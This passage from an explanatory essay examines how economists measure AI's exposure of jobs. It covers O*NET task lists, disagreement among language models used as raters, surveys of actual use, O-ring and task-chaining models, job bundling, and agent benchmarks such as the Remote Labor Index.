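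In a 2017 paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz and colleagues reported that scoring individual jobs instead of occupations in American data reduced the share at high risk from 38% to 9%, with everything else held constant. So most of the gap between the two famous figures comes from differences among people with the same job title. In *Work from Home*, Nestoriak and Oh (2026) used data on what employers require and also found meaningful variation in tasks between jobs in the same occupation.

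This improved on treating all clerks as the same, but it's not a reason to think 91% of jobs are safe. Time spent with clients protects a clerk's job only while clients still deal with clerks. Before callers could dial numbers themselves, a survey of telephone operators would also have recorded plenty of contact with the public.

### Tasks missing from the list

A questionnaire that lists twenty tasks can easily leave some out. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much is missing by asking workers to describe their days in their own words. They interviewed 132 people in six occupations and collected 2,726 reports of tasks (Nordqvist 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). They condensed these into 202 statements, which analysts at the O*NET Center accepted. Another 318 workers rated the statements for relevance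 and importance.

Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in the official database and 58 refined an existing entry. The researchers then checked both lists against reports from workers whose accounts they hadn't used. TaskNet covered 89% of the reported tasks and the official list covered 79%. The gap was smaller for activities mentioned in job advertisements, of which TaskNet covered 72.5% and the official list 70.2%, according to EconoTimes' _Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database_ (2026).

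The official list looks more complete by those figures than by the headline number of 79 missing tasks. Nearly 40% of the TaskNet statements were new, but they raised coverage by only ten percentage points, so many of them must describe details or less common parts of the work. Six occupations are also too few to show how large the gap is in others.

TaskNet's estimates of exposure moved in both directions. They therefore don't support, as a general rule, the argument people sometimes make that AI will displace fewer workers than the lists suggest because jobs contain a lot of hidden human work. For example, if interviews revealed that the bakery assistant spends a tenth of her time watching the queue to decide when to bake, and that task scored 0, her exposure would fall from 0.25 to 0.225. If she instead spent that tenth replying to online reviews, which scored 1, her exposure would rise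 to 0.325, which is over the threshold.

Interviews have gaps too, since they pick up only what people think to mention. A pilot might not mention using the radar's test pattern as a reminder, for example. TaskNet's 89% compares one group of workers' descriptions with another's, so a task that nobody mentions wouldn't lower it. Researchers can reduce these gaps, though, by interviewing more people, watching some of them at work, and updating the list.

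### When different AI models do the scoring

Even with a complete list, researchers would still have to rate each task. Rating nearly 19,000 tasks by hand is slow, so they increasingly have language models do it. In May 2026, a column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, reported that the share of occupations classed as highly exposed ranged from 2.7% to 51.5%, depending on the model used.

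The study behind the column, *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026), gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same task descriptions and Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. Average exposure was 14% with one model and 51% with another, and some pairs of models agreed on the label for only 57% of tasks. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the example of accountants, whom Claude rated as highly exposed and Gemini as much less exposed. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 originally scored economists' exposure at 10%, while GPT-5 scored it at just over 50% and Claude at 80%.

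Some of the rise since GPT-4 could reflect real progress in what models can do, but that can't explain why three models from about the same time give such different results. The rubric leaves the rater to decide a good deal, including what extra software a company might build and what would count as equal quality. Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, since it uses the technology under study to measure its own reach.

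The disagreement carries over into research on employment. Yin and colleagues used each model's scores to estimate how AI had affected jobs in American counties, with the same workers and job figures each time. Exposure was associated with a statistically significant fall in employment under some scores, but under others the estimate was slightly positive and could easily have been due to chance.

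Better instructions seem to make models' ratings more consistent. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) addresses a narrower question, whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. When two other models repeated the main model's ratings using this rubric, the correlations across occupations were about 0.97. One of the three models still scored everything somewhat higher, averaging 33 out of 100 while the other two averaged 29, and that difference would matter to anyone using a cut-off.

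Models that agree can still be wrong, however, because training on much the same text could lead them to make the same mistakes about what a nurse does all day. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which describes a British index, points out that a model can also give the same answer every time even if another model disagrees. Yin, writing in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), wants researchers to keep using the scores but publish the range of plausible results, which would at least stop a reader from taking 14% or 51% as a fact.

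### Scores compared with actual use

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by finding out what people already do with AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important activities listed for their occupation, said which ones they did, and then said which of those involved generative AI.

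Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations and between 7% and 44% of the variation across tasks, depending on the score. Office clerks used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with a lot of freedom in how they did their jobs tended to use AI more.

People who did the same task also differed widely in whether they used AI. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but the share using it did not exceed 70% for any task. Lebovitz and colleagues had seen similar differences between hospital departments. An exposure score describes a task, so it can't explain why one office uses AI for that task and another doesn't.

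A high exposure score may be correct even where use is low today, because people may not have adopted a feasible use yet. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that use will deepen as more people gain experience. If so, the gap between exposure and use exists mostly because adoption takes time.

Records of conversations with AI offer far more data than a survey, but they are hard to match to a list of occupations. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fell under "Edit written materials or documents". Bick and colleagues point out that only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task lists include that activity. Other workers also edit, but they do it as part of tasks such as drafting a contract or writing up research, and their lists include those tasks instead. A chatbot's users are also not representative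 of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations produced 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but make up 3.4% of American employment. Switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign of the estimated effect on jobs.

Tomlinson and colleagues also found that in 40% of Copilot conversations, the user's activities and the AI's had nothing in common, which bears directly on Hutchins's argument. When a user asks how to print a document, for example, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while Copilot is teaching someone to use it. If the user is an accountant, this help doesn't automate any accounting, but it may reduce the work of a colleague on the IT desk who took no part in the conversation.

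### What longer lists leave out

Even if interviewers had recorded every task and all the models agreed on the scores, the forecaster would still be adding up tasks one at a time. In the formula for the bakery assistant, the score for email doesn't depend on what happens at the counter, and the shares of time stay as they were before the AI was introduced. The official list also doesn't give the tasks in order, so *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) used a GPT model to generate a sequence for each occupation.

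If the owner switches to email orders and lockers, the assistant no longer serves anyone at the counter, a task that took 45% of her time and had an exposure score of 0. Her job's exposure score was only 0.25, but the change removes about 55% of her work, including the time saved on email, minus the minutes it takes to fill the lockers.

The same AI could also leave her busier. Suppose quick email replies bring in a fifth more customers, and she keeps the counter. Baking and serving now take 84% of her old working day instead of 70%. Email takes 12% instead of 20%, because there are more messages but each takes half as long. Even if reordering stock takes no longer, her work adds up to 106% of the old day. In both cases the original list was complete and the scores were correct.

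Adding tasks to the list wouldn't solve this, because the missing information isn't about any single task. A task list doesn't record how many radiologists read each image, so "Interprets mammograms" would get the same score in Sweden and the United States. The saving in the MASAI trial, however, depended on having a second reading to drop.

Frequent updates would help track changes. EconoTimes reports that AI had already created or reshaped five of the TaskNet tasks, including designing prompts and reviewing AI-written legal material. Annual interviews would find more of these tasks, but only once people were doing them, and someone forecasting employment in 2035 needs to know about them beforehand. Some economists have therefore replaced the weighted average with models in which the value of one task depends on how well the others are done.

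### The case for a common list

None of this gives economists a practical way to do without a task list. Barley spent nearly nine months watching how two hospitals used their new scanners. One observer spending nine months on each of the 923 occupations in the database would need almost 700 years. TaskNet's method, with 22 interviews per occupation, would take about 20,000 interviews to cover them all, which a well-funded project could manage.

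A shared list also makes results comparable. If one researcher divided nursing into 12 tasks and another divided accounting into 60, nobody could tell which occupation was more exposed or combine the results into a national estimate. The lists also seem to get the broad pattern right. Tomlinson and colleagues' scores, which come from real conversations, correlate with Eloundou and colleagues' predictions at 0.73 for individual occupations and 0.91 for broad groups.

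That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both sets of scores use the same descriptions of occupations. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, makes this point about Eloundou and colleagues' measure and another that scores the human abilities an occupation needs. The second measure is based on a survey, described in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), in which 2,000 people judged whether various AI applications could be used for each of 52 abilities. The methods differ, but any mistake in their shared database could affect both. Yu adds that neither one measures observed job losses.

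Errors about individual workplaces may cancel out in an average if employers respond to AI in different ways. One bakery might install lockers and need fewer assistants than the scores imply, while another attracts more customers and needs more, so that the total over thousands of shops is about right. But employers often buy similar tools and copy each other, and then the errors would all be in the same direction.

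## Economic models in which tasks depend on one another

A forecaster who averages task scores treats a job as a sum of separate tasks. If AI takes over an operation that fills half of everyone's day, the employer would need half as many workers for the same output, and the rest of the work would stay the same. This calculation, which we can call simple averaging, is a useful benchmark. Careful economists don't offer it as a forecast, but Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear a job is 80% exposed tend to picture 80% of it disappearing.

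In 2026 economists published several models in which operations depend on one another. Some of the papers present this dependence as a reason to expect fewer losses than the scores imply, but the same models can predict more losses with different parameter values.

### When qualities multiply

Two operations are complements if doing one better raises the value of doing the other well. Let x and y be the quality of two operations, each between 0 and 1. If output is x + y, improving y by 0.1 adds 0.1 whatever x is. If output is

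$$Q = x\,y$$

then the same improvement adds 0.05 when x is 0.5 and 0.09 when x is 0.9. A bakery that gets every order right gains more from better bread than one that loses half its orders.

Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one bad part can ruin everything else. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor applying the idea to automation: when a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the human steps that remain become more valuable.

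In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a single worker's job as several operations whose qualities are multiplied together to determine output. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among the operations, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets. If the employer rents a machine that does an operation at a fixed quality, the worker spreads the freed time over the rest.

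In a simple example, a worker has one unit of time for two operations. Working alone, the worker spends half the time on each, does each at quality 0.5, and produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first operation at quality q, the worker spends all the time on the second and does it at quality 1, so output is q. A machine with quality 0.4 does the first operation worse than the worker did, but it raises output from 0.25 to 0.4.

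Imas sets out the general version. If a worker with h hours and productivity a does all n operations, output is the first expression below. If machines of quality θ take over k of them, it is the second:

$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n} \qquad\qquad \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

To raise output, a machine that takes over one of a worker's two operations has to be half as good at it as the worker was. If the worker had 20 operations, the machine would only have to be 38% as good.

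That seems too favorable to the machine because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. A bearing taker who spends twice as long on a bearing doesn't get one that is twice as good. If quality rose with the square root of time instead, the machine in the two-operation case would have to be 71% as good as the worker, so the effect would be weaker but would not disappear.

*Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments. The researchers rotated cashiers between the usual job and one in which a machine did part of the work, and found some direct evidence that people put more into the task they keep. But a shop with the same number of customers presumably needs fewer cashiers if each one works faster.

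### From output to jobs

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, but their arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. In the two-operation case, simple averaging predicts that the employer needs half as many workers for the same output. Multiplying instead of averaging gives 0.25/q times as many, where q is the machine's quality. A machine with a quality of 0.4 therefore cuts the number of workers by 37.5%, but one with a quality of 0.8 cuts it by 69%. The two forecasts agree when q is 0.5, the worker's original standard, so any better machine displaces more people than simple averaging predicts, if customers buy the same amount as before.

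Customers may buy more, however. Suppose each worker produces g times as much, the price falls in proportion, and ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The number of workers is then multiplied by

$$g^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

With a machine of quality 0.8, g is 3.2. The number of workers then falls by 44% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by 79% if it is 1.5. An occupation with the same exposure score and the same machine can therefore shrink or grow, depending on the elasticity.

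Better quality also can't always substitute for more output. If AI frees a lawyer to prepare a case more carefully, the client gets better representation, but every client still needs a lawyer. In such work, a firm could use AI without saving labour.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that wages can rise when machines take over part of a job. Whether they do depends on how well machines can do the rest. Without any machines, the worker adds 0.25. If a machine does the first operation at 0.8 and no machine can do the second, output without the worker is zero, so the worker adds 0.8. If another machine can do the second operation at 0.8, the employer could produce 0.64 without the worker, who then adds only 0.16. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

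### Jobs with only a few operations

An employer saves a worker's whole wage only when machines have taken over all of the worker's tasks. Imas gives the example of a machine that costs $10 million to buy and connect to everything else. A company has much more reason to buy it if it takes over a worker's only remaining task than if it takes over one of 20, because the company would then still need somebody for the other 19. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers than management consultants, even though consultants score higher on exposure. A driver's job is mostly driving, since someone else usually loads the truck and plans the logistics, while a consultant researches, analyses, presents and looks after the client.

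One reader commented on Imas's essay that such jobs might disappear abruptly. A company might not automate any of a job for years, until other companies have worked out how to automate 19 of the job's 20 operations, and then buy the automation for all 19 at once. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that companies may need to adopt several machines together, even when the machines improve smoothly. If so, steady employment in an occupation is weak evidence that employment there will stay steady.

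The operations are hard to count. O*NET lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation, but anyone could split "drives the truck" into steering, braking and watching the mirrors. A task list doesn't show how many operations need separate solutions, which is the number that matters. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 broad categories and had a language model estimate the time spent on each. In only 2% of occupations did one category fill more than half the time. By that measure, few occupations are as narrow as Imas's truck driver, although some of them employ a great many people.

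### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* deals with the order of operations. The authors assume that a job is a fixed sequence of steps and that every step is necessary. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, with a person checking only the last. They call such a run a chain. If the result is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again at no cost except another check. The expected time is the length of one check divided by the chance that every step succeeds:

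$$\text{time} = \frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_m}$$

For an illustrative case, take a weekly report at the bakery. Someone has to collect the sales figures, work out why some loaves sold out, and write a summary for the baker. Each step takes eight minutes by hand, so the report takes 24. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and a check takes four minutes. Checking each step separately takes

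$$3 \times \frac{4}{0.9} \approx 13.3 \text{ minutes}$$

while one check at the end takes

$$\frac{4}{0.9^3} \approx 5.5 \text{ minutes}$$

On its own, each step goes from eight minutes to about 4.4, a saving of 44%. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI at least halves the time it takes, so all three steps would score 0. But the chain cuts the time for the whole report by 77%. Neighbouring steps can therefore lead to much more displacement than their average score suggests.

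Now suppose only someone who was in the shop can explain why the rye bread ran out, so a person has to do the middle step, which takes eight minutes. The AI steps before and after it each need a separate check, and the report takes 16.9 minutes. If the human step came last, AI could do the first two steps with one check, and the report would take 12.9 minutes. The tasks are the same in both cases, but using AI saves 30% of the time in the first and 46% in the second.

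In another example from the paper, half of the steps are fairly easy for AI. The firm does better to use no AI at all if these steps alternate with hard ones, but it gains from handing both to AI if they are next to each other.

However, AI may take over a middle step even when a person is better at it. The paper gives an example in which a person can do the middle step in six minutes and AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time. Considered alone, the step should stay with the person, but that would break up the chain and leave a slow neighbouring step to be done by hand. Giving each step to whichever does it better takes 35.4 minutes, if the paper's units are minutes, while having AI do all three in a chain takes 15.6. The person checks about four attempts on average and accepts the one that works.

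Chaining also affects when AI saves time. In the paper's two-step example, doing everything by hand takes 14 minutes. As a measure of AI quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92, the time falls to about 10.3 minutes. Chaining the steps then becomes worthwhile, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality rises from 0.92 to 1. Extending the earlier trend would badly underestimate the later saving. This is a reason to expect some displacement to come late and then quickly, even if AI improves at a constant pace.

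The weakest assumption is that a check at the end is as quick and reliable as a check along the way. According to the paper, longer chains might take longer to check, which would only reduce the saving. But the model also assumes that the person notices every failure. In the bakery's report, the whole chain succeeds on 73% of attempts. If the assistant missed half of the failures because the summary read well, about 16% of the reports she accepted would be wrong. The hourly positions on the Royal Majesty's chart also looked right to officers who saw only the result of a long calculation.

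### How much chaining there is so far

A test of the model combined exposure scores with records of what people had used Claude for. In O*NET occupations, AI did neighbouring tasks in runs that averaged 1.45 tasks, which is longer than chance would produce, though most runs were a single task. In comparisons of similar tasks in different occupations, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one next to it. Whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference.

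A GPT model had supplied the order of the O*NET tasks, so the authors also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had written down in sequence. Among processes with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for a smaller share of the work when those steps were scattered. The authors couldn't detect this effect in O*NET, and they attribute the difference to the better record of the order in the business processes. That is plausible, but the business-process data were weaker in another way, because the authors had to take the exposure and usage labels from the most similar O*NET tasks.

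These results are consistent with the model, but the data show only that people used Claude for two neighbouring tasks, not that anyone let it run through both and checked only the second. Neighbouring tasks also tend to be similar, which could explain why people used Claude for both, and the comparisons can only partly control for this. The usage records date from early 2025 or before, so they provide little evidence about the agents that now work through long sequences of tasks alone.

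### Why an employer keeps operations together

If handing off work took no time or effort, an employer would give each operation to the cheapest person able to do it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives the example of a professor who wipes the board. A cleaner would do it for less money, but the professor would have to stop the lecture, find one and explain what to do. Wiping the board therefore stays in the professor's bundle, the set of operations that one worker does because splitting them up would take too much extra time and effort.

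Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks how technology changes which tasks are bundled into one job. In his model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer pays an expert's wage even for the simple tasks in that job. But if a second person does the simple tasks, whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what happened before. Employers set the boundary between jobs where these costs balance.

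An invented example shows how AI can move it without automating anything. A client's tax return needs two hours of sorting records and one hour of advice. An accountant costs £60 an hour and a clerk £20. If the accountant does everything, the return costs £180. If the clerk sorts the records, the accountant needs c extra hours to understand what the clerk did, and the cost is

$$20 \times 2 + 60 \times (1 + c)$$

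When c is an hour and a half, splitting the work costs £190, so the accountant does it all. If AI prepares a good summary of the file and c falls to half an hour, splitting costs £130, so the firm would hire clerks. The accountant's time per client would fall from three hours to one and a half, while total human work would rise from three hours to three and a half. Simple averaging would predict no displacement of accountants, because people still sort all the records and give all the advice.

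Automation can then move the boundary between the jobs back. Suppose AI learns to sort the records, but only somebody who knows the client can tell it what to look for. The accountant might run it herself, leaving the clerk with nothing to do. Gans finds that a bundle of tasks can protect the top job in this way while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. If anyone can use the machine through a standard interface, automation instead splits the job in his model.

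Employers can redraw jobs in either direction, so ignoring the redesign can bias an estimate of AI's effects either way, according to an earlier abstract of Gans's paper. Researchers would have to measure how job boundaries changed, and an exposure score doesn't include that information.

### Weak bundles, strong bundles and messy jobs

Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, focus on the cost of separating a task from the rest of a job. If the cost is low, the job is a weak bundle, so AI takes the task and the human job narrows. In a strong bundle, where the cost is high, AI helps a worker who still sells the whole service. Jobs with the same exposure score can therefore have either result.

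In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano names three things that make a bundle of tasks strong. The first is unpredictable demand, as when a routine customer service call turns into a delicate complaint and the company can't tell beforehand which calls need a person. The second is that doing one task may help with the next. The third is that when several contributors produce one result, it's hard to say who caused a failure, so clients and regulators want a person to answer for it.

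Their book *Messy Jobs* contrasts such work with "clean" jobs, which consist of one repeated task whose result is easy to verify. According to *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026), Garicano's example of a clean job is truck driving, and his favourite example of a messy one is a bank manager who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances, but the manager must absorb the research before the meeting.

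A weak bundle can hurt workers even if they keep working. Suppose 100 people split their time equally between two tasks, and AI takes over one. If all 100 now do the other task full-time, its supply doubles, and its price falls unless customers buy twice as much. Garicano and his co-authors find that breaking jobs apart raises productivity most but can lower wages for this reason. If customers buy no more than before, only 50 full-time workers are needed, the same result as simple averaging. Fewer workers would lose their jobs if the bundle were strong.

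Travel agents are his example of a weak bundle. Online booking separated ticket sales from advice. Employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000, while pay for the remaining agents has risen from 87% to 99% of the average private-sector wage.

Accountants are his example of a strong bundle. Frey and Osborne gave them a 94% probability of automation in 2013, and the US had 1.6 million accountants and auditors a decade later. This is a fair point against the old forecast but weaker evidence about the future, because it comes from before AI agents could do much accounting, and the later growth he cites is only a projection. He also risks calling a bundle strong just because the job survived. The three traits help avoid that because they can be looked for in advance, but they can also change. MASAI showed that one radiologist and some software could do most of the work of two readers,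 and regulators can change who may answer for a result.

### People who leave a job that survives

Freund and Mann show how workers can be displaced even when the number of jobs is stable. In their model, workers have different skills and an occupation requires several of them. When AI takes over one task, workers in the occupation spend more time on the others. If that task is processing information, a clerk who was unusually good at it loses the advantage that led her to take the job, and tends to leave for one that pays less. A colleague who is good with customers stays and earns more. The biggest gains go to people who used to avoid the occupation because they were bad at the task that AI now does.

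These simulated wage effects are based on skill estimates from an American survey that began in 1979, and the model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. They can't show how many jobs there will be. But they suggest that the workers most at risk may be those who are best at the exposed part of their job, who aren't necessarily in the most exposed occupation.

Early signs suggest that customers combine tasks differently when AI is involved. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) examines job postings on the freelance site Upwork. In postings related to AI, 8.4% of task pairs had rarely appeared together before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. Nearly all of these pairs joined two tasks that had each been common separately. Hourly contracts for AI-related work also involved about 41% more hours, after adjusting for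 the type of work and the month.

Part of this is expected, because the largest group of unusual pairs joined an AI task, such as generating video, to a traditional one, such as editing. The researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, caution against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to be recombined with one another. Freelance projects are also much easier to reorganize than permanent jobs, so they may show the change earlier and exaggerate it.

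### Which parts of Hutchins's argument the models contain

In all these models, what one person should do depends on what everyone and everything else does, which is the first step of Hutchins's argument. The models also include some operations that a machine creates for people, such as checking the end of a chain or reconstructing work that a colleague started.

But these models mostly start from a fixed set of operations. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* states in a footnote that it leaves out the creation and disappearance of steps. Its model could describe a receiver replacing the bearing takers on a ship. It could not describe an officer now having to set a depth alarm and notice two small letters on a screen, unless someone had already added those operations. The officers of the Royal Majesty learned too late that they needed to check for the letters.

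The models can also get the direction of a dependence wrong. Multiplying qualities assumes that one bad operation spoils the result. The navigators Seifert and Hutchins studied made many mistakes, and hardly any affected the ship's position, because colleagues caught them. Suppose three people each do an operation correctly 90% of the time, and the others catch nine out of ten errors. All three operations come out right

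$$0.99^3 \approx 97\%$$

of the time. A machine now does the first operation perfectly but notices nobody else's mistakes, so the remaining two people catch only half of each other's errors. The result is right 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a perfect machine can make a group less reliable. In Gans and Goldfarb's model it would free the others to do better work.

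An economist could easily include that effect in a model, but discovering it is harder because somebody has to watch the people at work. A reader who brought up Hutchins in a comment on Gans's essay at EIG raised the related problem that exposure scores need tasks to be stable, countable units, while the mechanisms Gans describes suggest that where one task ends and another begins depends on how the work is organised. If so, a model of dependence built on O*NET's tasks may describe how the entries in a database fit together rather than how the work does.

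### New tasks and whole systems

Acemoglu and Restrepo allow the set of tasks to change, weighing displacement against new tasks that people do better than machines. But their new tasks create demand for labour across the economy, while Hutchins's new operations may only add work for someone who already has a job. Checking the bakery's weekly report is a new operation that takes 5.5 minutes, and it exists only because 24 minutes of other work disappeared. New tasks can also go to different people, as when dial telephones created work for technicians but little for operators.

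Timothy Bresnahan, an economist at Stanford, argues that AI replaces systems rather than tasks. On this view, a company asks whether another way of producing the result would be better, rather than which of an employee's operations a machine could do. Some of the old operations may have no counterpart in the new method. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2020) likewise shifts the focus from separate uses of AI to the system around them. Chaining is a limited version of this, since a company can hand over a whole run of steps at once, but the steps stay the same.

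Replacing a system can displace far more people than simple averaging predicts, because tasks that score 0 can disappear along with the rest. It can also take longer. Garicano and Paul Heaton studied American police departments that adopted crime-mapping technology in the 1990s and 2000s. Owens reports that buying the computers did not by itself lower crime or help the police solve more crimes. The gains came where departments also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible for results. A department that had not yet made these changes would have seemed to show that the technology made no difference.

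## AI that takes over a whole process

A company that replaces its whole way of working can eliminate even the operations that people do better than machines. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads Hutchins as a reason to expect few job losses. If the skill of a navigation team belongs to an arrangement of people, charts and instruments, an engineer can try to build another arrangement that finds the ship's position without the people. Hutchins's argument explains why it can be hard to replace one person in a system with a machine, but Halverson noted that such a system doesn't have to include people.

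AI could take over a whole process in two ways. An agent might become good enough to take over somebody's role as it stands, so nobody has to reorganise anything. Or somebody might build a new organisation out of agents and take customers from the old one.

### An agent in a human role

An AI agent can use the same emails, forms and spreadsheets as the person it replaces, so the colleagues who handle the steps before and after may not have to change anything. AT&T's switch, by contrast, needed a dial on every telephone. Suppose the bakery's owner employs a clerk to answer wholesale orders, update the stock sheet and send invoices. An agent with the clerk's email account and passwords could take over on Monday, and the baker would still get the same list at five each morning. In Hutchins's terms, the representational states would be the same as before.

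The substitution assumption would then be roughly true of a whole job, even though it often fails for a single operation. But people in a role pick up a lot of information that nobody sends them. The clerk hears through the wall that an oven has broken, and stops promising rolls for the afternoon. An agent has to find that out from the records, ask somebody, or do without it. When a test is used to judge how close agents are to taking over roles, it therefore matters whether they are given the context or have to look for it.

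### Tests that supply the context

The largest test of AI on ordinary work comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with 6,648 O*NET tasks that a language model could plausibly speed up by at least 10%. They collected about 12,000 realistic examples of them and had five models, from a pool of 41, attempt each example. People experienced in the work then made more than 60,000 ratings of how a manager would receive the answers. Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

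Longer tasks were only slightly harder. If T is the number of minutes a task takes a person, the chance of a usable answer was about

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.02\,-\,0.27\log_{10}T)}}$$

which gives 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for a task of 100 minutes, and 55% for one of 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. This matters for whole processes. If a 100-minute task were a string of ten short ones that all had to succeed, the chance would be 0.68 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 2%. The model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* multiplies success rates in that way, and the MIT results suggest that it may be too pessimistic about long chains.

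Part of the explanation may be that the researchers capped answers at 700 words, and that some tasks take people two days only because people read and write slowly. Length mattered far more in earlier research by Kwa and colleagues at METR, mostly on software and research tasks. If success fell with length as steeply as it did there, a model that succeeded on 62% of 100-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of 1,000-minute ones.

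Every example task in the MIT study came with all the information needed to do it. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes work that depends on opening files, navigating software, or going back and forth with other people. They add that giving an AI the same information in a real workplace may be difficult, costly or against the rules. Applied to the bakery, the study would test whether a model can answer a wholesale customer after somebody has typed out the customer's history, the prices and the state of the ovens.

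OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also uses self-contained assignments, based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025, the best models' work was approaching that of these experts in quality. Models did better when they got more context, which benefits employers who are willing to collect it.

That same month, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in another benchmark. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which created the benchmark with the Center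 for AI Safety. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and a project counts as completed only if human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

Both benchmarks supply the context, so missing context can't explain why AI looked nearly expert in one and nearly useless in the other. The freelance projects often require several finished products made with specialist software. One client sent a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was a misshapen block.

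Scores have risen quickly since then. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was completing 15.8% of the projects to a professional standard. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The top score doubled about four times in 13 months. It can double only once more before reaching the 100% limit, so its growth will have to slow even if AI keeps improving at the same pace.

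Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will give usable answers 88% to 97% of the time on most of the text-based tasks in their study. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress won't slow. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025, and the freelance scores have risen since then, so it seems less certain that the projection is an upper bound.

An agent that can do the work may still be too expensive. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost

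$$\frac{150}{0.158} \approx 950 \text{ dollars}$$

which is far above the median human price. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, the figure would be about $363. Those are worst cases, since most projects didn't reach the cap, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced lower prices. But the client would still have to look through the failures to find the successes.

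The Remote Labor Index is good evidence that agents can take over a growing share of freelance commissions, but weaker evidence about permanent employees. A freelance project is work that somebody has already separated from the rest of a business, or in Garicano's terms, a weak bundle. The client has decided what to ask for, gathered the files and written the brief. The clerk in the bakery would do much of that herself.

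### When the agent has to find the context

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tried to automate some of its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools themselves, and Epoch held them to the standard it expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that stronger models released later didn't meet the staff standard either.

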